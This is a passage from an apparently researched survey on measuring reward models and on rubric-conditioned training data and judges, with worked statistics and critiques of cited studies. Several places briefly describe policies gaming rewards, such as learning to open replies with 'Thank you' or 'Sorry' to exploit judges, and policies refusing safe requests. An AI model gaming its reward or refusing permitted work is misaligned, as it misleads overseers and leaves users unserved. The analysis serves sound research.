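In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a question and the reward model picks one. If the answers can be checked, the share of correct picks measures the reward model without anyone having to train a policy. Malik and colleagues did this with 113 reward models and 16 answers to each question, on tests of mathematics, code, factual recall and instruction following. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated with their best-of-16 results at 0.87.

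Best-of-N is closer to training than a benchmark is, because the reward model compares answers from a single model. But the model that answers never changes, so it never learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Only the top answer counts, so the result doesn't depend on how the reward model orders the other 15 or how far apart it scores them. The test also needs a model that is sometimes wrong, so Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak one, because stronger models gave too many correct answers for the choice to matter.

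### Training a policy on the signal

The most relevant test is to train a policy on each signal and evaluate the policies with a separate measure. If the judge that supplied the rewards also grades the result, a policy that has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes will look better. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards for robots, recommends monitoring training with measurements independent of the reward.

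Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of their reward models and averaged each policy's scores over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. Reward models trained on deliberately reversed labels did badly on RewardBench 2, and the worst, which scored about 6%, produced a policy that scored 38.0. Above a modest RewardBench 2 score, higher scores made no visible difference to the policy's performance. A reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 60.2, while one that scored 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8.

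Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score, about 73, also had the best best-of-16 result. But the policy trained with it reached only 54.5, barely above its starting score. The reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was an early version of Tulu 3, a different line of models descended from the same base. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the reward model itself.

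Lai and colleagues found an even sharper difference between two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. When they used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

A judge can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, when a user is upset after a bad presentation, a judge might prefer the sympathetic answer because it has bullet points. The label is correct, but a policy trained by this judge will learn to write bullet points. On one set of human preferences, RRM-32B gave the wrong reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

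Lai and colleagues trained policies with different judges and found that a judge's accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policy. Counting a judge's choice as correct only if its reason was also right raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. However, they appear to have had only seven judges, and with so few, a correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and decided which explanations matched them, so the stricter measure may partly reflect how closely a judge resembles Gemini. This measure can't be applied to an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number.

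The evidence that RM-Bench predicts policy performance is just as thin. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and policy performance, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. They used four reward models, and their p-value of 0.07 is consistent with twelve data points, presumably one for each model on each of three kinds of task. Those points aren't independent, so the abstract's claim that RM-Bench "strongly correlates" with policy performance overstates the evidence.

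### Why accuracy and training results differ

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose half of a policy's answers about burns say when to see a doctor. One reward model scores these answers 0.51 and the others 0.50, and another scores them 0.8 and 0.2. Both are 100% accurate, but the variance of the first one's scores is 0.000025 and that of the second is 0.09. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the minimum time needed for a given improvement grows in proportion to

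(reward variance)^(−1/3).

All else equal, this minimum is about 15 times longer for the first reward model. Multiplying all of that model's scores by a constant would help only if it had no larger gaps between scores elsewhere, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate one policy's answers clearly and give nearly equal scores to another's, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

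Some mistakes in ranking can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy in which the push on each answer is

push = probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are mediocre and deserve a reward of 0.5, 2% are excellent and deserve 1, and the rest deserve 0. The average reward is 0.32. Training pushes the policy towards each kind of answer by that kind's share of answers times the difference between its reward and the average. The push is 0.60 × 0.18 = 0.108 for mediocre answers and 0.02 × 0.68 = 0.014 for excellent ones, so training mostly makes the policy more mediocre. If the reward model wrongly gives mediocre answers 0, the average drops to 0.02, the push towards them becomes −0.012, and the push towards excellent answers rises to 0.020. The reward model would score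 worse on a benchmark because it fails to rank mediocre answers above bad ones, but the policy would move towards excellent answers sooner.

Shang and colleagues also show that an error on an answer the policy hardly ever writes has almost no effect. They built versions of accuracy that give less weight to harmless errors. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation could still be weak.

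A policy can perform poorly because of the learning algorithm or the starting policy, even if the reward model ranks answers well. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends examining the reward mechanism as well as the policy it produces.

### A fair test of criteria

All these tests compare finished reward signals. Finding out whether rubric-conditioned generation made one of them more reliable takes a comparison in which nothing else changes. The natural design crosses two choices: whether the model that writes the answers has the criteria, and whether the judge that labels the pairs has them. A writer with the criteria is told to meet them in one answer and to break some of them in the other. Each combination produces a set of preference pairs, and each set trains its own reward model. The accuracies here are invented:

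| | Judge labels without criteria | Judge labels with criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Writer has only the question | 70% | 74% |
| Writer also has the criteria | 72% | 75% |

Conditioned generation adds 2 points, the difference between the rows in the left-hand column. The judge is the same in both rows and has no criteria, so only the answers differ. Conditioned labelling adds 4 points, the difference between the columns in the top row. Using both adds 5 points, not 6, because their effects partly overlap. A paper that compared only the 70% with the 75% would report a 5-point gain from "rubrics", and a reader could easily credit all of it to better answers.

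The comparison is fair only if all four sets use the same questions, the same writer model and the same number of pairs. Answer lengths should also match, as should the length gap between better and worse answers, since a reward model can learn that gap instead of the criteria. The reward models should start from the same model and use the same training settings. Filtering can make the sets unequal. If a check removes a quarter of the pairs from one set, that set becomes smaller and probably easier.

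Labels by construction need an extra column because no judge assigns them. They can be compared with a judge's labels on the same answers, as Yang and colleagues did when they relabelled RLCD's pairs. Their main comparison, between RLCD and RLAIF, changed both the answers and the source of the labels. This is common because papers usually test a complete new method against the complete method it is meant to replace. Such a test shows a developer which method to use, but not which part of it is responsible for the improvement.

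Some papers isolate the effect of the scoring method. Yue and colleagues kept the answers and the judge model fixed and found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it wrote its own rubric before scoring. Results like this apply only to scoring with a rubric, not to answers written with criteria.

The design also needs a control in which the writer is told only to write a "better" or a "worse" answer, without any criteria. Asking for two answers of different quality makes pairs easier to label, whatever the criteria are. If this control also reached 72% in the left-hand column, the 2-point gain would come from asking for a contrast, not from the rubrics. RLCD's prompts for "helpful" and "unhelpful" answers are close to this control.

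### How many test pairs are enough

Small differences need large tests. Suppose one reward model is right on 70% of all possible pairs and another on 73%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each reward model is tested on different pairs, the number of pairs that each needs is

n = 7.85 × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.27] / 0.03² ≈ 3,550,

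where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate.

Testing both on the same pairs is more efficient, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't help to separate them. Suppose exactly one of them is right on 15% of the pairs: the better one alone on 9% and the other alone on 6%. The number of pairs is then

n = 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 1,300.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, but its score gives the small domains as much weight as the large ones. If the reward models disagree equally often in every domain, the score is only about as precise as an average over 1,290 equally weighted prompts, which is barely enough for the second calculation and too few for the first. Within a single domain, the difference would have to be much larger to be detected, about 8.5 points for the 160 prompts on precise instruction following.

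These figures account only for luck in the choice of test pairs. Training a second reward model on the same data with a different random seed would give a somewhat different accuracy, so comparing methods of producing training data requires several training runs per method. A single run of each can show that one reward model is more accurate than another, but the difference may come from the seed rather than the data.

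### Test pairs from the same recipe

A large test can still mislead if its pairs were made the same way as the training pairs. If a developer makes every worse answer by deleting something from the better one, a reward model that has learned only to prefer longer answers will score 100% on the test. Adding more pairs of this kind would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Public benchmarks don't fully avoid this. RM-Bench's chat answers contain inserted errors, and more than half of the factuality items in RewardBench 2 use wrong answers from a model told to make subtle mistakes. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had the most trouble when all the wrong answers contained natural errors. A reward model trained on answers with deliberate errors may therefore have an advantage on these items that it wouldn't have in practice.

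A safer test uses pairs of ordinary answers, generated without criteria by the policy that the reward model will train. The labels should come from people who don't know how the reward model's training pairs were made or, where answers can be checked automatically, from a program. Many of these pairs will be close in quality, so accuracy will be lower than on pairs with deliberate faults, but these are the comparisons the reward model has to make when it is used to train the policy.

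## Do reward models trained on rubric-conditioned answers do better?

Reward models trained on rubric-conditioned answers, which a model writes when given a rubric, have mostly beaten those trained on ordinary answers labelled by a judge. But their advantage shrank when the judge improved, and the stated criteria explain only part of that advantage.

Much of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, when the models that wrote and judged the answers were weak by today's standards. This evidence is more useful for explaining why conditioned answers help than for predicting how much they would help now.

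### When the prompt supplies the label

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared RLCD, which takes its labels from contrasting prompts such as "harmless" and "harmful", with RLAIF, in which a judge picks the better of two ordinary answers. The same model, either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B, generated the answers and acted as RLAIF's judge. They trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on 2,000 human-labelled pairs.

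| Model that made the data | Harmlessness, RLAIF | Harmlessness, RLCD | Helpfulness, RLAIF | Helpfulness, RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.6% | 52.4% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| LLaMA-30B | 45.7% | 55.9% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

The widest gap is nearly 17 points, for harmlessness with the smaller model. But RLCD's reward model was right only 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. The gap is so wide because RLAIF's reward model was wrong 64.4% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small judge asked which answer is "less harmful" may pick the more harmful one simply because the question contains the word "harmful". Some of the judge's instructions also asked for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

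The gap disappeared when the researchers gave the LLaMA-30B judge a few worked examples. RLAIF's accuracy on harmlessness rose from 45.7% to 57.0%, slightly above RLCD's 55.9%. That difference is too small to mean much with 2,000 test pairs, and so is RLCD's half-point lead on helpfulness at the larger size.

The policies trained with these reward models show the same pattern. Human raters compared 200 pairs of answers for each task, on a scale where the two scores add up to 9 and 4.5 is a tie. With data from LLaMA-7B, RLCD's policy beat RLAIF's by 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness and by 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness. With data from LLaMA-30B, the scores were 4.71 to 4.29 on harmlessness and 4.51 to 4.49 on helpfulness.

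A small difference in reward model accuracy can also be a poor guide to the results of training. The reward model from the judge with worked examples was slightly more accurate than RLCD's, but the resulting policy kept giving the same evasive reply. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologised, said it wasn't sure how to help and offered to ask some questions. When GPT-4 compared the two policies, it judged this one less harmful 57.9% of the time and RLCD's more helpful 56.9% of the time.

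We can work out roughly where RLCD's advantage came from using Yang and colleagues' test with relabelled answers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the original RLCD policy to each alternative.

| Task | RLAIF, 7B data | Relabelled RLCD, 7B data | RLAIF, 30B data | Relabelled RLCD, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8% | 86.0% | 60.3% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 85.4% | 86.3% | 47.8% | 47.3% |
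| Story outlines | 78.5% | 88.8% | 35.9% | 36.4% |

RLAIF and relabelled RLCD use the same judge but differ in whether the answers were written from contrasting prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of the answers. In four of the six cases, RLCD did about equally well against both. So once a judge assigned the labels, contrasting answers seem to have been about as useful for training as ordinary ones. They were somewhat better for harmlessness at the larger size and worse for story outlines at the smaller size. The prompts apparently helped mainly by supplying better labels than a weak judge could, and much less by producing better answers.

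This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4 never compared the two judged versions with each other. GPT-4's judgments also differed from people's. With data from LLaMA-30B, GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's story outlines in 64.1% of comparisons, while human raters slightly preferred RLCD's, by 4.76 to 4.24.

If labels were the main benefit, repeating this test with a current judge could easily produce a tie or favour the judge. Labels from prompts should keep an advantage where a fault is easy to insert but hard to find, such as one wrong dose in a long medical answer. The judge would have to find the error, whereas the model writing the answer was prompted to insert it.

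### Giving the criteria to the writer or to the judge

Shen and colleagues ran a larger comparison of four methods in 2024, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the writer and judge. A guideline listing several aspects of quality was given to the judge in RLAIF and to the writer in RLCD and RMBoost, so the comparison tests whether criteria help more in the writer's prompt or the judge's. The fourth method, West-of-N, pairs the best- and worst-scoring of several answers written without criteria.

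The researchers used three datasets: QA Feedback, with questions about Wikipedia passages; UltraFeedback, with general requests; and TLDR, with summaries of Reddit posts. They trained reward models on the generated pairs alone, on each dataset's original pairs alone, and on both together. The table shows accuracies averaged over three small reward models (Gemini-Nano-1, Gemini-Nano-2 and PaLM 2-XXS) and the three datasets.

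| Source of the generated pairs | Generated pairs alone | Generated and original pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.8% |
| RLAIF | 65.6% | 74.4% |
| West-of-N | 68.0% | 76.9% |
| RLCD | 69.5% | 78.6% |
| RMBoost | 70.0% | 80.3% |

Adding RLAIF's pairs to the original ones lowered accuracy in all nine cases, while adding RMBoost's raised it in all nine. In this test, the criteria helped more in the writer's prompt. But West-of-N's pairs alone also beat RLAIF's by 2.4 points, more than half of RMBoost's 4.4-point lead. Some of the benefit may come from pairs whose answers differ more in quality, whether or not the writer's prompt includes criteria.

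Reward models trained only on generated pairs were less accurate in every case than those trained on the original pairs. One reason, according to Shen and colleagues, is that the test pairs resemble the original training pairs. The proportion of generated pairs in mixed data also matters. It was usually 30% to 50%, and accuracy fell in a pilot with seven generated pairs to every original one.

The gains were also smaller for stronger reward models. RMBoost's pairs added an average of 5.9 points for Gemini-Nano-1 but only 1.4 for the larger Gemini-Nano-2. With Mistral-7B, an open model, Shen and colleagues report statistically significant gains of about 0.5 points on UltraFeedback and 0.4 on TLDR, but gains this small would matter little in practice.

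### How much the stated criteria add

As a control without stated criteria, Shen and colleagues also replaced the named aspects in RMBoost's prompts with general words such as "good" and "bad". The results are for Gemini-Nano-1, trained on the original pairs plus the data listed in the first column.

| Data added to the original pairs | QA Feedback | UltraFeedback | TLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.67% | 79.69% | 74.61% |
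| RLAIF | 61.33% | 76.17% | 73.83% |
| RMBoost with only "good" and "bad" | 63.67% | 88.28% | 75.78% |
| RMBoost with named aspects | 67.97% | 90.23% | 77.34% |

RMBoost provides the most direct evidence about stated criteria in these studies. Naming the aspects added 4.3 points on QA Feedback, 2.0 on UltraFeedback and 1.6 on TLDR, or 65%, 14% and 44% of RMBoost's lead over RLAIF. On UltraFeedback, most of the lead came from asking for a good and a bad answer.

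The quality of the criteria could explain some of this variation. The guideline for QA Feedback is precise and requires every answer that the passages support, plus any background from a human-written reference answer that the passages confirm. The guideline for UltraFeedback fits its task badly. The dataset contains general requests, but one of the guideline's five aspects requires an article to be "faithful to the original press release", and another requires the assistant to end with its confidence as a percentage. Better criteria might have produced larger gains. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that RMBoost assumes the people writing the prompts know all the criteria that matter.

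The differences may also be partly due to chance. The three test sets contain 1,272, 4,239 and 83,629 pairs, but almost all the reported accuracies for these small reward models are multiples of 1/256, as they would be if each test used only 256 pairs. The paper doesn't mention a sample of that size. If the tests did use 256 pairs, the 95% interval around a QA Feedback score is about 6 points either way, and the 4.3-point gain amounts to 11 pairs.

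Pooling the three datasets makes the evidence slightly stronger. Naming the aspects would have made the reward model right on 20 more of the 768 pairs. If the two reward models disagreed on 15% of the pairs, luck in the choice of test pairs would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. That figure doesn't include variation between training runs. Naming the aspects probably helped, since the difference has the same sign on all three datasets, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

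Two other variants help explain why these pairs are useful. The first omitted the judge's final check, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on QA Feedback and 1.2 on UltraFeedback, and didn't change it on TLDR. Removing suspect labels therefore mattered less than naming the criteria, perhaps because the check also discards hard pairs with correct labels. The second took the better answer from the dataset and had the model write only the worse one. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on QA Feedback and 2.0 on TLDR, but fell by 0.8 on UltraFeedback. Much of the pairs' value may come from having a bad answer with a known fault.

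The writer's ability also matters. With GPT-4 as the writer, RMBoost's data raised Gemini-Nano-1 from 63.67% to 66.02% on QA Feedback. With GPT-3.5, the result was 63.28%, no better than using the original pairs alone. Stronger models may therefore write better conditioned pairs, but they also make stronger judges. Shen and colleagues don't report RLAIF results with GPT-4 as the judge, so their experiment doesn't show whether a stronger model helps more as a writer or as a judge.

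More detailed criteria can also make a reward easier to exploit. Yang and colleagues removed many mentions of politeness from RLCD's prompts because the policy quickly learned to raise its reward by starting most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". When they used prompts that covered only harmlessness, the policy often gave answers unrelated to the conversation, which are harmless but useless. GPT-4, asked only about harmlessness, still preferred this policy to RLAIF's in 80.3% of comparisons.

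### Benchmarks and ordinary answers

For Crome, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash choose five attributes and rewrite UltraFeedback answers, changing one attribute at a time. After they added tied pairs and filtered the data, the training set was about 3.5 times its original size.

They compared Crome with an ordinary reward model trained on the original pairs, and with RRM, a rival method that enlarges the dataset by a similar amount. RRM only recombines existing answers, for example by pairing a relevant answer with an answer to a different question. The results below are RewardBench scores for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, averaged over three training runs. The "separate" models score each answer individually, while the "paired" models take both answers as input and select one.

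| Test | Separate: original data | Separate: RRM | Separate: Crome | Paired: original data | Paired: RRM | Paired: Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| reWordBench | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| UltraFeedback, held-back pairs | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

Crome does best on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and its lead is much larger than the variation between runs. Most of the lead comes from safety, where Crome beat RRM by 6.5 to 12.4 points across three base models and both types of reward model. Crome also beat RRM on reasoning in all six comparisons, but it did slightly worse on ordinary chat in five of them and worse on the harder chat questions in three.

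reWordBench contains RewardBench pairs with changes that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant text. Crome's paired model leads RRM's by 8.0 points there, but it was already 5.3 points ahead on the unaltered pairs. Its accuracy falls by 15.1 points when the text changes, compared with 17.9 for RRM. So about a third of the lead comes from greater resistance to irrelevant changes, and neither model is close to ignoring them.

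The last row covers held-back UltraFeedback pairs, which nobody rewrote to contain a fault. On these, Crome was less accurate than the ordinary reward model by about half a point. Srivastava and colleagues fairly describe the results as similar, but Crome had 3.5 times as much data and still did no better on the kind of pairs that the original dataset contains.

This result may not count against Crome. The held-back pairs come from the same source as the original training pairs, so they probably share accidental patterns, such as a bias towards longer answers. A reward model that has learned to ignore length would lose points on this test even if its judgment is better.

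Best-of-N sampling is a partial check, because the reward model chooses among ordinary answers. Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote several answers to each of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, and GPT-4 compared Crome's choice with that of the reward model trained on the original data. With four answers per prompt, Crome won 28.1% of the comparisons, lost 13.9% and tied the rest. With 32, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. Its share of wins grew only because there were fewer ties. Excluding ties, Crome won 67% of the comparisons in both cases. The results against RRM are almost identical.

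This is better evidence of a real improvement than the benchmark scores, although it depends on GPT-4's judgment. Shen and colleagues found something similar with RMBoost. They used each reward model to pick the best of nine answers, and a larger model trained on the original preference data generally preferred the RMBoost reward model's choices.

A safety test, which also used ordinary answers, had each reward model choose among 32 answers to harmful requests from WildGuardTest. Crome's choice was harmful 39.4% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the ordinary reward model and 41.7% for RRM. Crome chose refusals to harmless requests about as often as the others did. But all three reward models did worse as they had more answers to choose from. With only two, Crome's choice was harmful 32.2% of the time and the ordinary model's 32.8%. The increase was smaller for Crome, but even it tended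 to favour harmful answers over safer ones, and reinforcement learning would push a policy in the same direction.

Crome's results don't show how much the attributes themselves contributed, because the comparison with RRM also changes the source of the text. Crome's new answers come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much newer model than those behind UltraFeedback. When a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, chose the attributes and rewrote the answers, the paired model's lead over RRM fell by at least half, from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method doesn't rely only on the rewriting model's knowledge.

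The tied pairs also helped, since every version with them did better than one with only the attribute rewrites. The version that scored best on RewardBench makes its ties by attaching two answers to an unrelated question, which needs no criteria. A control like RMBoost's, with Gemini asked simply for a "better" or "worse" version of each answer, would show what naming an attribute adds. Without that control, Crome is good evidence that the whole method works, but only weak evidence that stating criteria helps.

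### Pairs built from rules, without an ordinary reward model

Developers can also use such pairs without training an ordinary reward model on them. In their 2024 work on rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues used the pairs to set the weights in the formula that turns a grader's checks into an extra reward.

They measured the policies with an F1 score, which combines safety on harmful requests with usefulness on safe ones:

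F1 = 2 × safety × usefulness / (safety + usefulness).

The policy trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. The rule-based and human-feedback policies were about equally safe, but the rule-based one refused far fewer safe requests. Such refusals lower the score, so a policy that never gave a harmful answer but helped with only 85% of safe requests would score 91.9. Because the helpful-only policy already scored 95.8, much of the 5.4-point gap between the rule-based and human-feedback policies reflects how much the human safety data reduced usefulness.

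This is mainly evidence for rubric-conditioned scoring, since the grader has the rules whenever it checks an answer. Mu and colleagues chose not to turn their rules into training data for a reward model, because some of the detail could be lost in the process. For instance, a rule against judgmental refusals might become a general preference for a friendly tone. They present this as a potential problem, but it is a reason for caution about all the reward models in the earlier comparisons, which had to infer the criteria from examples.

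The newest study, *SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), trained policies directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. The pairs were built from a model specification, a developer's document describing how its model should behave. The study drew ten sets of 8 to 13 rules from OpenAI's specification and collected 277 to 720 pairs for each set. Each pair had one answer that broke the rules and one that the model wrote with the rules in its prompt. The rule-breaking answers came from a model's failed attempts to follow the rules on difficult questions, so they should be closer to natural mistakes than answers with deliberate faults. However, a judge had to identify the failures, so the labels don't depend only on how the answers were produced.

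| Policy | Compliance before training | Compliance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Compliance rose for every set of rules and every policy. The gains are notable for so few examples, but GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and may make some of the same errors as the judge that selected the pairs. As in RMBoost's pilot, more constructed data wasn't always better. The best mixture had three parts preference pairs to one part ordinary instruction data, and a higher proportion of pairs lowered compliance.

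Wang and colleagues also report that the policies kept or improved their general abilities, but the evidence is thin. Nearly all the scores on several of the general-ability tests are multiples of 1/59, which suggests that each test used only 59 questions. On IFEval, the test of format instructions, Qwen3-8B scored 13.6% before training, while Viswanathan and colleagues measured 77.3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size. The low starting score suggests a problem with the test or the way the model was run, so the small gains over it are hard to interpret.

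SpecAlign shows that answer pairs made with written rules can teach a current model to follow those rules. It doesn't show that the rules had to be in the writer's prompt, because it didn't test having the model write the preferred answers without the rules and a judge select those that complied. None of these five studies uses recent writers and judges while changing only whether the writer has the criteria. RMBoost's comparison with "good" and "bad" comes closest, but it dates from 2024 and may use 256 test pairs per dataset.

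## Does a scorer judge better when it is given the criteria?

A good rubric usually improves a judge's choices, most clearly when the question contains explicit requirements that the judge would otherwise miss. A rubric the judge writes for itself helps much less, and can make a strong judge worse on ordinary questions.

"Rubric-conditioned" here describes the scoring, not the answers, which models generally wrote from the question alone.

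### How a scorer uses a rubric

The most explicit method is to ask the judge about one criterion at a time and add up the points. In the burn example from the start, Answer A earned 10 points and Answer B earned 4. Changing the winner would have taken at least two wrong verdicts. For example, if the judge had overlooked both A's list of signs that need a doctor and B's advice to pop blisters, B would have won by 8 points to 6. Checking five criteria separately for two answers takes ten calls to the judge, while giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score per answer takes two.

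A pairwise judge reads the question, the rubric and both answers, and picks a winner. In Liu and colleagues' judging prompt for *OpenRubrics*, the judge first checks both answers against a "gatekeeper", the most important rule that it can check objectively, such as a paragraph limit. It considers qualities like style afterwards, so a vivid answer that ignores the instructions shouldn't win. But a rule that is easy to check may not matter much. In the burn rubric, the easiest rule to check is the 150-word limit, which is worth 1 point out of 13.

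A developer can turn a pairwise verdict into a score. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares each rollout with one reference answer from the same policy. The judge sees the two answers in both orders, because judges can favour whichever comes first. A rollout earns 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once, and 0 if it loses both times.

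Developers can also train a reward model to output "yes" or "no" depending on whether a response meets a stated principle, such as "the answer warns against popping blisters". The score can be the log-odds of "yes", ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of "yes". A probability of 0.9 scores 2.2, and 0.5 scores 0. Unlike an ordinary reward model, this kind can apply any principle a developer writes.

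These methods can also be combined. A program can count the words, a judge can check the medical criteria, and an ordinary reward model can add an overall score that credits good advice the rubric leaves out, such as taking off jewellery. Mu and colleagues similarly added their rule-based formula to the score of an existing reward model. The developer must decide how much each part counts, and a large weight on the overall score brings back the hidden standard that the rubric was meant to replace.

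### Reward models that read a rubric

Liu and colleagues used the *OpenRubrics* data to train Rubric-RM, which consists of a rubric writer and a judge, both built on Qwen3-8B. Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% across ten tests. The best competing model of similar size, RM-R1-7B, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, averaged 61.7%. The paper's abstract reports this difference of 8.4 percentage points as an improvement of 8.4%.

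That version of RM-R1 starts from Qwen2.5, an older family of models, so the two differ in their base model and training data as well as in the use of a rubric. Untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 57.7% when it wrote and applied its own rubrics, so training added 12.4 points. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gain depended on rubrics, because it doesn't include a Qwen3-8B model trained on the same pairs without them.

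Rubric-RM's lead over RM-R1-7B varied widely with the type of test. In five of the ten tests, the scorer has to pick the answer that follows explicit instructions. Rubric-RM led by an average of 13.0 points on those and 3.7 on the others.

In the same paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% as a judge on its own and 71.3% with rubrics written by GPT-4.1 Mini. Nearly half of that gain comes from precise instruction following, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. If the judge compared the right answer with each of the three wrong ones in turn, guessing would give 0.5³ = 12.5%, so without a rubric it probably did no better than chance. On ordinary chat, however, the rubric lowered its accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%. Some of the overall gain may also come from GPT-4.1 Mini's reading of the question rather than from the use of criteria.

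Rubric-ARM, by Xu and colleagues, trains a rubric writer and a judge alternately by reinforcement learning. They first hold the writer fixed and reward the judge for picking the preferred answer and for addressing every criterion. Then they hold the judge fixed and give the writer a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer, and 0 otherwise. The writer is given only the question, so its rubric can't simply identify the preferred answer. But a rubric that leads the judge to the preferred answer for a bad reason still gets the full reward.

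One example shows how the criteria help. A user asks whether a thumb war is violent, and one of the two answers is about armed conflict. JudgeLRM-7B, which judges without a rubric, chose that answer. Rubric-ARM, whose first criterion required the answer to address thumb wars, chose the other one.

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the same ten tests, 4.7 points above Rubric-RM. Its lead was smaller on a creative writing benchmark that none of the compared models had trained on, where it scored 63.2%, Rubric-RM 60.3% and RM-R1-7B 59.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger general model listed in the main results without a rubric step, averaged 78.5%, so the small reward model did worse even with a rubric.

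Two changes to the training each lowered Rubric-ARM's average by more than 2 points. Training the writer before the judge lowered it to 72.4%, and removing the reward for addressing every criterion lowered it to 72.6%. Almost three-quarters of each drop came from the 160 prompts on precise instruction following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to about 25%. Voting over five sampled judgments for each pair closed most of that gap. Both changes seem to have made the judge less consistent on strict instructions, but they made little difference elsewhere.

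*CDRRM*, by a different team (Liu and colleagues), lets the rubric writer see both answers. They trained the writer on 3,000 examples and gave its rubrics to an unmodified Qwen3-8B judge, which averaged 85.8% across three benchmarks. Fine-tuning the judge as well raised this to 87.0%. The paper's reported average improvement of 5.7% over earlier rubric-based reward models is relative. The absolute difference is 4.8 points, between a 14-billion-parameter version of CDRRM at 88.3% and a 32-billion-parameter rival at 83.5%.

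BR-RM-Qwen-8B is a closer match in size, and the paper doesn't class it as rubric-based. It averaged 85.2%, 0.6 points behind CDRRM with the unmodified judge. The gap is larger on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. CDRRM scored 81.1% on those, and BR-RM-Qwen-8B scored 76.1%.

A rubric writer that sees both answers can decide which one is better and then write criteria that favour it. For example, if it notices that Answer B recommends popping blisters, it would write a criterion against popping blisters. The judge's choice then partly repeats the writer's. This is a reasonable way to compare two answers, but the rubric is no longer an independent standard. The method is also awkward for reinforcement learning, because sixteen rollouts form 120 pairs and each pair could need its own rubric.

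### Human-written and model-written criteria

If a rubric written by a model doesn't help a judge, the rubric may be poor or the judge may be using it poorly. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by giving the same judges rubrics written by people.

Their benchmark has 1,147 difficult pairs selected from public datasets. In some pairs, the question has many requirements, including unstated ones. In others, the worse answer looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria they agreed on. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

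| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

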